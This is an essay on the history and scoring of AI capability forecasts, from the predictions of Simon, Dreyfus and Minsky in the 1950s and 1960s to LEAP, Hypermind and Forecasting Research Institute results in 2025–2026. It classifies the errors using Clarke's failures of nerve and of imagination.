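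Simon's reason was that programs could already do such things on a small scale. In 1958 he and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined how good those programs were. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program still had bugs when they described it in print, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

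Dreyfus found the same pattern in geometry. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but by 1963 they were not. A reviewer had praised the program for a proof about isosceles triangles that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

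Simon's most quoted prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), which traced early AI predictions to their original sources, dates it to 1960, though people often cite a 1965 reprint. In the same passage, Simon expected that people would still do some manual jobs, drive earth-movers and serve customers face to face, because of comparative advantage. If a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but digs only twice as fast, and machines are scarce, more gets done when machines keep the accounts and people dig. Simon was therefore not predicting mass unemployment, but his prediction of what machines would be able to do was still far too early.

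The most extreme quotation may be invented. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Since nobody can show what Minsky said, the quotation can't be classified. In 1967, however, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also too early.

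### What AI researchers believed at the time

Muehlhauser puts the peak of hype about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973, but researchers of that period were less united than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years.

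Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulating nerve cells within the next decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. In the same article he gave two reasons why prophecies tend to be too timid, which are similar to Clarke's two failures. People assume growth is linear when it is exponential, and they predict from past trends, so they foresee faster trains but overlook the aeroplane.

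At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer already in use, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He had noticed that a claim that something is possible can't be proved wrong if it has no deadline.

After about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might come soon. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. The collection of published forecasts he used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn colleagues about what would follow if expectations rose too high again.

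That collection is a poor guide to opinion, though. Of its 65 forecasts, 5 come from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who mostly knew one another, and 23 from people whom one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser also suspects that sceptical researchers had less reason to publish forecasts. He guesses that he might have believed the hype if he had spent under fifteen hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, and that after more than forty hours his views would have been close to Shannon's and Pierce's, but he can't be sure because he knows how things turned out.

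### Dreyfus on digital computers

Dreyfus mocked other people's predicted dates, and he also argued that digital computers could not do certain things at all. He expected them to manage rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, but to have little success at chess and Go. He expected them to fail completely at everyday activities such as understanding ordinary language or recognising varied and distorted shapes.

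One of Dreyfus's arguments was that a program cannot reliably pick out the relevant facts. Somebody betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results, but the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list every fact that might matter. A program that checks them all never finishes, and one that ignores some in advance will sometimes miss the one that matters. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they keep such facts at the edge of awareness without examining each one.

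Another of Dreyfus's arguments is about language. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings are just as open, so a program that needs definite meanings must settle every word before it can settle any. Dreyfus saw no way out of this circle for a digital machine. A modern language model avoids it by adjusting its representations of all the words in a passage together, over many steps, so it never has to fix one word first.

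Dreyfus concluded that real progress on everyday tasks would need "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Read literally, this wrongly rules out digital computers, because today's language models run on digital chips. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the step-by-step symbolic programs of the day, and that his criticisms of those programs were largely right, for roughly the right reasons. On that reading, Dreyfus made neither of the errors Clarke describes. Muehlhauser counts Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who examined Dreyfus's paper in *AI prediction case study 2*, among those who think he was right on many points.

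The literal claim has two false premises. The belief that a brain-like machine needs new hardware was already doubtful, since Shannon had written in 1963 that computers were simulating networks of up to a few thousand nerve cells. A digital computer can imitate a machine that works differently from itself. But nobody in 1965 knew how to train such a network to use language, and Dreyfus could not have learned from any published fact that it would work. The literal claim is therefore both a failure of nerve and a failure of imagination, but it is classified as a failure of nerve under the rule that published facts come first.

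Dreyfus allowed for a discovery, but he expected it in hardware, much as Newcomb had hoped that neutralising gravity would make flight possible. In both cases the discovery came elsewhere. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, came very close to Clarke's definition of a failure of imagination when he objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think none existed.

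### Minsky and Papert on neural networks

Papert also co-wrote the most famous negative verdict of the period. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) analysed the perceptron, a simple neural network that adds up weighted pieces of evidence and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold.

For example, the machine can't compute XOR, which means outputting "yes" only when two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ. Let the weights be a and b and the threshold t.

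- Inputs 0 and 0 must give "no", so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give "yes", so a > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give "yes", so b > t.

Adding the last two gives a + b > 2t, and 2t is at least t. The machine therefore also outputs "yes" for 1 and 1, which is wrong, so no choice of weights works. Minsky and Papert used much the same reasoning to prove that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small area can't tell whether a drawing is in one piece.

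An extra layer solves the XOR problem. A middle unit z gives 1 only when both inputs, x and y, are 1, and the network answers "yes" when x + y − 2z is more than ½. The totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0. According to *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, researchers knew by 1962 that networks with several layers could handle XOR, but no method of training them was widely known in the West. The Soviet researchers Ivakhnenko and Lapa published one in 1965.

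Minsky and Papert wrote that their "intuitive judgment" was that extending these networks to many layers was "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it, became widely known in 1986 and proved the judgement wrong. But it was neither of Clarke's failures, because they had presented it as a guess and invited others to test it. If they had stated it as fact, a strict judge could have called it a failure of nerve, since the Soviet paper was already available to them, just as Tsiolkovsky's work was available to the critics of rocketry whom Clarke describes.

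Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that people had read *Perceptrons* as proof that the neural-network approach was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He conceded that some hostility lay behind the research, along with a wish to stop money going into uses he thought misguided. The book may also get too much credit for the slowdown in perceptron research. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that Minsky and Papert argued in the 1988 edition that this work had already slowed for lack of new results.

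### Lighthill and McCarthy

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more requests to fund AI, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on the subject, and in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) he blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of combinations a program has to consider.

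Chess shows the scale of the combinatorial explosion. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means considering 35¹⁰, or roughly 2.8 million billion, lines of play. Faster computers help little when the number grows this quickly. But programmers were already using alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. At best it cuts the count to about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million, without changing the move chosen, and Deep Blue could examine some 200 million positions a second. The count still grows exponentially with pruning, but the computer can look much further ahead before it becomes unmanageable.

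Lighthill wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". This was a harsh but defensible description of the field in 1972, but it failed as a forecast within about twenty years, when neural networks learned to read handwritten postcodes and cheques. Even in 1972 there was evidence against a strong reading of the claim, since Dreyfus, a critic of the field, had reported in 1965 that several programs could learn to recognise hand-printed letters.

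Elsewhere Lighthill was careful, and refused to speculate beyond the year 2000. He reported a general view, which proved right, that it was unrealistic to expect broad systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century. Some able scientists had written to him predicting that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. About the longer term, he said only that the brain's self-organising abilities "may actually be unattainable" through clever software, which is too tentative to fit Clarke's categories. British AI research still lost the confidence of its funders for almost a decade because of his report.

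John McCarthy, who had given the field its name, replied to Lighthill in 1974 in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. His own prediction about chess was too pessimistic, unlike Simon's. He wrote that better versions of the existing search methods would not be enough for master-level play, because a program would need to recognise patterns and chess ideas. In 1983 the chess machine Belle earned the title of master in the United States, mainly by searching faster on special hardware.

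Nobody had shown in 1974 that deeper search alone would be enough, so no published fact refuted McCarthy. His flat claim that it would not be enough is a failure of imagination, though only about one method. Later in the review he wrote that master-level chess "probably" awaited the ability to handle patterns, and that hedged claim is neither kind of failure. He also lost a £250 bet with the chess master David Levy on how much computers would improve by 1978. For Go, he thought a program would certainly have to split a problem into parts and combine the separate results. AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional in 2016, had no separate step for this. It combined search with neural networks that recognised promising positions, which is closer to what he had said chess would need.

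### Radiologists and forecasting bots

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks this forecast as missed, citing a rise in the number of American radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and a continuing shortage.

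The Ledger's evidence covers only half of Hinton's forecast, which is whether software can read scans better than radiologists. That is a question about capability, and by 2021 some systems matched or beat radiologists at single tasks such as finding breast cancer on mammograms, but none could do the whole job. Whether hospitals will need fewer radiologists is a separate question about use. Cheaper scan-reading can lead doctors to order more scans, and radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures. William Preece made a similar mistake when he saw the telephone only as a substitute for messenger boys. Hinton's forecast combines a claim about timing with a claim about use, so it counts as neither a failure of nerve nor a failure of imagination.

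A more recent verdict was correct when it was made but quickly went out of date. On 31 July 2025, in his newsletter *Telling the Future*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that on social and political questions even the strongest language models "still can't compete" with top human forecasters. The published evidence supported him. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters.

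A year later de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, said the bots were now close. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July 2026 that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, and bots then held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. De Neufville works with a company that builds such bots, but these results don't depend on him. The blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calculated that, in theory, parity was about six months off. It also reported that several people in the field thought progress had been faster than the calculation assumed, and that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

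De Neufville doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge until they solved open mathematical problems. He also came to think that hard-to-explain human judgement matters less than he had believed, because people often rely on it when the full analysis would take too long, and a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. His 2025 statement was true when he made it, so it is not an error. The statistician Nate Silver made a bolder claim that year. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that Silver gave AI 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen gave it one or two. Silver's claim was about timing, and it greatly underestimated AI's progress.

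### The verdicts side by side

| Verdict | Kind of claim | Error | Result under the four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion in ten years | Date | Overestimate | Neither |
| Gelernter, 1960: interesting number theory by 1963 | Date | Overestimate | Neither |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do, in twenty years | Date | Overestimate | Neither |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can't handle everyday language | Impossibility | Underestimate | Both, if he meant all digital computers |
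| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | Date | Overestimate | Neither |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: many-layered networks are "sterile" | Impossibility, as a guess | Underestimate | Neither |
| Lighthill, 1973: handwriting "out of reach" | Present state | Underestimate, if a forecast | Neither as worded; nerve if he meant "never" |
| Lighthill, 1973: no general learning systems before 2000 | Date | None | Neither |
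| McCarthy, 1974: better search won't reach master-level chess | Impossibility, for one method | Underestimate | Imagination, without his later "probably" |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Date and use | Overestimate | Neither |
| de Neufville, 2025: models can't match the best forecasters | Present state | None | Neither |
| Silver, 2025: 10 to 15 years until they do | Date | Underestimate | Neither |

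Ten of the twelve are "neither". This is partly because people remember quotable dates, and partly because AI's founders did much of the predicting, whereas most of Clarke's experts on flight and rocketry were critics of somebody else's project. Experts who said "never" are rarer in AI, and sorting them raises a problem that mostly doesn't arise with Clarke's own cases.

### The brain as proof that intelligence is possible

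The human brain is a physical object that understands language, recognises faces and proves theorems, so everybody has always known that intelligence is physically possible. Anyone who said that no machine could ever do one of these things was denying what a known fact implied, which is a failure of nerve. But until somebody built such a machine, nobody knew how to do it. Anyone who ruled it out was therefore also missing the decisive fact, which is a failure of imagination. Every mistaken claim that AI could never do something seems to fit both descriptions. Since the rule puts published facts first, it would classify all these mistakes as failures of nerve, and the distinction would not separate any of them.

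People who think the mind is more than the physical brain will reject the first step. Dreyfus did not reject it, since he treated the brain as the prototype for a better machine.

An example in nature shows that a result is possible, but not that people can achieve it with the means they have. Birds had always shown that something heavier than air can fly, but Clarke didn't rest his case against Newcomb on them. A sparrow doesn't show that an engine, a frame and a passenger can get off the ground. Likewise, Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that the Sun draws its energy from atomic nuclei, but this doesn't make Rutherford's remark about "moonshine" a failure of nerve, because nobody could copy the Sun.

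With computers the gap is narrower, because a computer is a universal machine. Shannon explained in 1961 that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. He added that the imitation might be very slow, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. His argument refuted the claim that no computer could ever think, but not the claim that nobody would find a way to program one to think.

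The example of the brain therefore refutes only those arguments against AI that, if sound, would also show that brains can't think. Muehlhauser describes a 1961 book in which the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's theorem, the result that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser replies that brains think without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why machines couldn't. If Muehlhauser describes Taube correctly, Taube's argument was a failure of nerve. The brain also refutes the claim that the combinatorial explosion defeats every system with a large store of knowledge, since people have one. It doesn't refute Dreyfus's argument, because he said that brains escape the difficulty by working differently. Minsky and Papert also anticipated the objection that brains are a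 counterexample. They answered that brains start out with far more structure than a perceptron, and that people take years to become general learners.

For arguments that pass, the question is whether anybody knew a method. One answer is to count a method as known once a small version works. Papert's analogy is the Wright brothers' first flight, which was a short hop on a beach. He found it hard to respect critics who complained that it didn't prove useful air transport was feasible. By this standard, neural networks were a known method by 1986 at the latest, when researchers reported one that had learned XOR after 2,232 rounds of training. Anybody who said afterwards that networks would never understand language would have had a failure of nerve.

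But small versions of many other methods also worked. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, and researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954. Neither developed into what its builders expected. Dreyfus remarked that, by such reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the Moon. Simon based his ten-year predictions on the same reasoning, so anyone who uses it to fault the underestimates would also have to excuse the overestimates.

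The Wrights' short flight was better evidence than the XOR network because engineers could use the law of lift to work out roughly what a larger engine would do. Nobody had a comparable rule for neural networks in 1986. Minsky and Papert had reported that perceptrons did well on very simple problems, got rapidly worse on harder ones, and usually improved little when made larger.

A better standard is that a method is known once somebody has published a small working version and evidence of how its performance changes with size. For language models, that evidence arrived around 2020, with measurements of how error falls as models and their training data grow. A confident claim in 1990 that computers would never do some language task would then be a failure of imagination, and the same claim in 2022 could be a failure of nerve. The answer depends on the year, as Clarke's definitions require.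 People could still disagree about how far a measured trend can be extended, and about tasks the measurements don't cover. Papert warned that a mechanism may do one task easily and be nearly incapable of another. A small perceptron can distinguish triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn to tell whether a figure is in one piece.

The argument that human intelligence proves machine intelligence possible was as sound in 1957 as it is now, but nothing about the brain helps predict when machines will reach a given ability. Simon's 1957 prediction about chess was off by thirty years.

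## AI forecasts by researchers, superforecasters and the public, scored

Since 2016, several organisations have asked hundreds of people the same forecasting questions about AI, with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to score many of the answers. AI's founders usually expected too much too soon, but most of the errors in these newer forecasts of what AI systems can do are underestimates.

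### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all mental work, by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened since, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that he had been too cautious and that most other people had been even more so. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, reading a leader's "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

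Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

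The first survey, in mid-2025, included a question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. The best AI score at the time was 19%. The median expert expected 31% at the end of 2025, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The public's medians were 27%, 38% and 50%. According to Todd, the actual scores were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median expert had given a one-in-four chance to a score above 93% by 2030.

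Todd says he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most. That is hard to reconcile with the published medians, because a straight line between the experts' 31% and 55% gives 43% for the end of 2026. Perhaps his 32% was for the end of 2025, in which case he was about as far off as the typical expert.

The panel also underestimated progress in coding. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030, on the hard problems of a programming benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This matched the forecast for the end of 2030, but a reader pointed out that the hard set then had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025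 at 53%, which would be eight problems.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of AI models' "time horizon" at the end of the year. The evaluator METR measures this as the time a human expert would need for software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes three days before the survey closed.

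Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd puts it at $100 billion by July. His own forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, which he thinks may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or the size of the economy.

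Todd's ranking of the groups is based on a small number of questions, and most of the answers depended on how fast the leading models improved. When progress is unusually fast, the most optimistic group will look best. The same test would have ranked optimists such as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky last in the 1960s.

A different group did better on the benchmarks for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts by 421 people, whom the website AI Digest had recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning engineering, slightly too high on a test of fixing software bugs (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%).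 But they underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

This group's benchmark scores are more likely due to its knowledge of AI than to its belief in rapid progress. Most members followed AI closely and knew how earlier benchmarks had behaved, and those who expected such machines only after 2030 did as well as the rest.

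### The MATH contest and the 2022 tournament

Forecasters were underestimating AI progress before ChatGPT. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, set up a forecasting contest on the website Hypermind. Forecasters competed for money by predicting the best AI score on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether the results fell within the range they had thought likely.

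The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google announced a model that scored 50.3%. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that this result was far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. The score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, was also far out in the tail, at 68% against a forecast of 57%. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on recognising actions in videos, and slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

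The contest was flawed because Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting team, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026, and the model reached 50.3% in 2022. Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, though he had no recorded predictions to prove it. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. He registered his own forecasts for the following year, as *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) recounts.

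The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote an account of it with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another in writing. The institute has since scored 38 of its 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of them concerned AI milestones, and this is how likely each group had thought the actual outcome:

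| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, experts forecasting in their own fields were no more accurate than superforecasters. The typical expert and the typical superforecaster both failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Both groups easily outscored a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the result was still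 no better than extending the trend.

### The moving dates in surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers go back further, but their best-known question can't be scored yet. In her 2016 survey, Katja Grace asked researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions, according to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second. In the third, with 2,778 researchers, the year was 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast moved one year earlier between the first two surveys and thirteen years earlier between the last two, a period in which ChatGPT came out.

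The 2016 survey put the date for a 50% chance later than an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which put it at about the middle of the century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) starts its history of such surveys with the older one and describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates, which doesn't fit the 2016 result. The two surveys asked different people, so the difference between them may not show a change of mind.

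The dates also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, the same researchers' 50% date for machines being able to fully automate every *occupation* was 2116, 69 years after their date for every *task*. The two dates should be close, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job. Even for one wording, the date depends partly on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher supplies only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst has to fit a curve to them and combine the curves.

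The surveys' shorter-term questions can be scored, with mixed results. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the researchers' overall timing "just right". But in December 2024, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd reports that OpenAI solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

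LEAP's members are also moving towards expecting faster progress. Among people who took both the first and the eighth survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, and the public hardly changed its estimate. The median expert now gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Once the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100 is included, the experts' even-odds date falls at about the 62nd percentile of their conditional forecast (0.5 / 0.8), somewhere around 2057.

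### Discounting a trend or missing a method

Nearly all of these forecasts are claims about dates, so under the four-question rule they are neither failures of nerve nor failures of imagination. The rule's test of what was already published still helps explain why a forecast was too low. A forecast that gave too little weight to a published trend resembles a failure of nerve, and one that missed a method nobody had published resembles a failure of imagination.

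The clearest case is FrontierMath in 2025. The main new method in AI at that time was training models to reason at length, by letting a model write out long chains of working and rewarding it when the final answer was correct. OpenAI had released its first such model in September 2024, and one LEAP member noted that the top scorer at the time was a reasoning model and that the approach was still young. The method itself could not have surprised the panel.

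The trend was public as well. Murphy and colleagues give the best FrontierMath score as about 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. Anyone could have extended those two points in at least two ways. A straight line adds 1.8 percentage points a month. Another method is to extend the odds, the share of problems a model solves divided by the share it doesn't, which rose from 0.0104 to 0.235 in ten months, or by about 37% a month. Odds suit a score that can't pass 100%, because constant percentage growth in the odds produces an S-shaped curve in the score.

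| FrontierMath score | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's median forecast | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Experts' median forecast | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Straight line | 34% | 77% | 100% |
| Steady growth in the odds | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Actual | 40% | 94% in September 2026 | |

The median expert forecast was below even the straight line, so it implied that progress would slow down from the start. Some panellists said this explicitly, including one who wrote that the fastest progress was over and that scores were "approaching the flat/end point portion of the S-Curve", although a score of 19% is normally near the beginning of one. Others, who had the same facts, pointed out that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023. The expectation of a slowdown is the closest thing in the records to a failure of nerve.

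The table also gives the doubters a partial defence. A forecast of steady growth in the odds would have been nearly right for 2026 but 37 points off for 2025, when the median expert was off by 9. With only two data points, it was reasonable to be unsure which curve to follow. Todd says he faced the same uncertainty in early 2025. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he usually forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also admits he had not appreciated that, on this kind of curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

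The MATH contest is harder to diagnose. When the forecasts closed in September 2021, hardly any systems had attempted the benchmark. In 2022, Google's largest general language model, PaLM, solved 8.8% of the problems, less than the forecasters expected. Further training on scientific and mathematical text raised this to 33.6%, and having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%.

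Increasing model size alone would therefore not have beaten the forecast. The voting method was published in March 2022, so the forecasters could not have known about it, and the last 17 points look like a failure of imagination. But training a model further on relevant text was an old technique, and that step alone took the score far beyond 12.7%. A commenter on Steinhardt's report said that scores on new benchmarks often rise suddenly. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who knew this history should have spread their probabilities more widely, even without a particular method in mind.

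The 2022 tournament probably contains both failures of nerve and failures of imagination. It began the month Google announced its MATH result, so participants could have learned from the first contest's mistake, yet superforecasters gave only a 9.3% chance to the score that models later reached. The Olympiad gold medal depended on training for long reasoning that became public two years after the tournament. The probabilities alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Participants wrote out their reasons, but the institute's summary of the scores doesn't compare those reasons with the outcomes.

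### The Millennium question and its small print

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Many people with low forecasts argued that current language models could not produce the new concepts that such a proof needs, and several wrote that AI would need "entirely new architectures". On the FrontierMath question, a mathematician had been "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math".

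Like Newcomb's claim about flight, these claims rule out only one method. Optimists pointed to the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025. Sceptics fairly replied that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while Millennium problems can take up a whole career. The scores don't show whether OpenAI's later solution came from scaling up known methods or needed a new one, so the sceptics' mistake could be a failure of nerve or a failure of imagination.

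The question's wording also makes the forecasts awkward to score. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He was influenced most by a statement in early 2025 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away, though he said he had to decide how seriously to take Hassabis.

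OpenAI's September 2026 solution can't meet the two-year condition before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The median expert's 10% will then count as slightly too high, even though AI solved the problem sooner than that expert thought likely. Todd calls his own 7% for December 2027 "woefully off", which is true of it as an estimate of mathematical progress, but it will score well on the panel's question.

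The institute first reported that the average expert in LEAP saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that the panel had predicted what share of its members would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone certain that 23% of members will choose it gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. The institute corrected its wording.

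### Errors about money

Epoch AI read the reasons 33 of its forecasters had given for their forecasts of AI revenue. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but in 2025 it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion.

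These forecasters extended the trend, but customers bought more than it implied. Clarke's remedy for failures of nerve is to follow known facts to their conclusion, and that would have produced the same underestimate. No missing discovery explains the underestimate either, unless one counts how much businesses would pay for programs that write code.

### What a low probability means

No group gave any outcome in these contests a probability of zero. Even the most sceptical tenth of LEAP experts gave AI about a 10% chance on the Millennium question by 2040. Clarke classified people who said "never", so his classes can't be used to measure how wrong someone was to say "2%".

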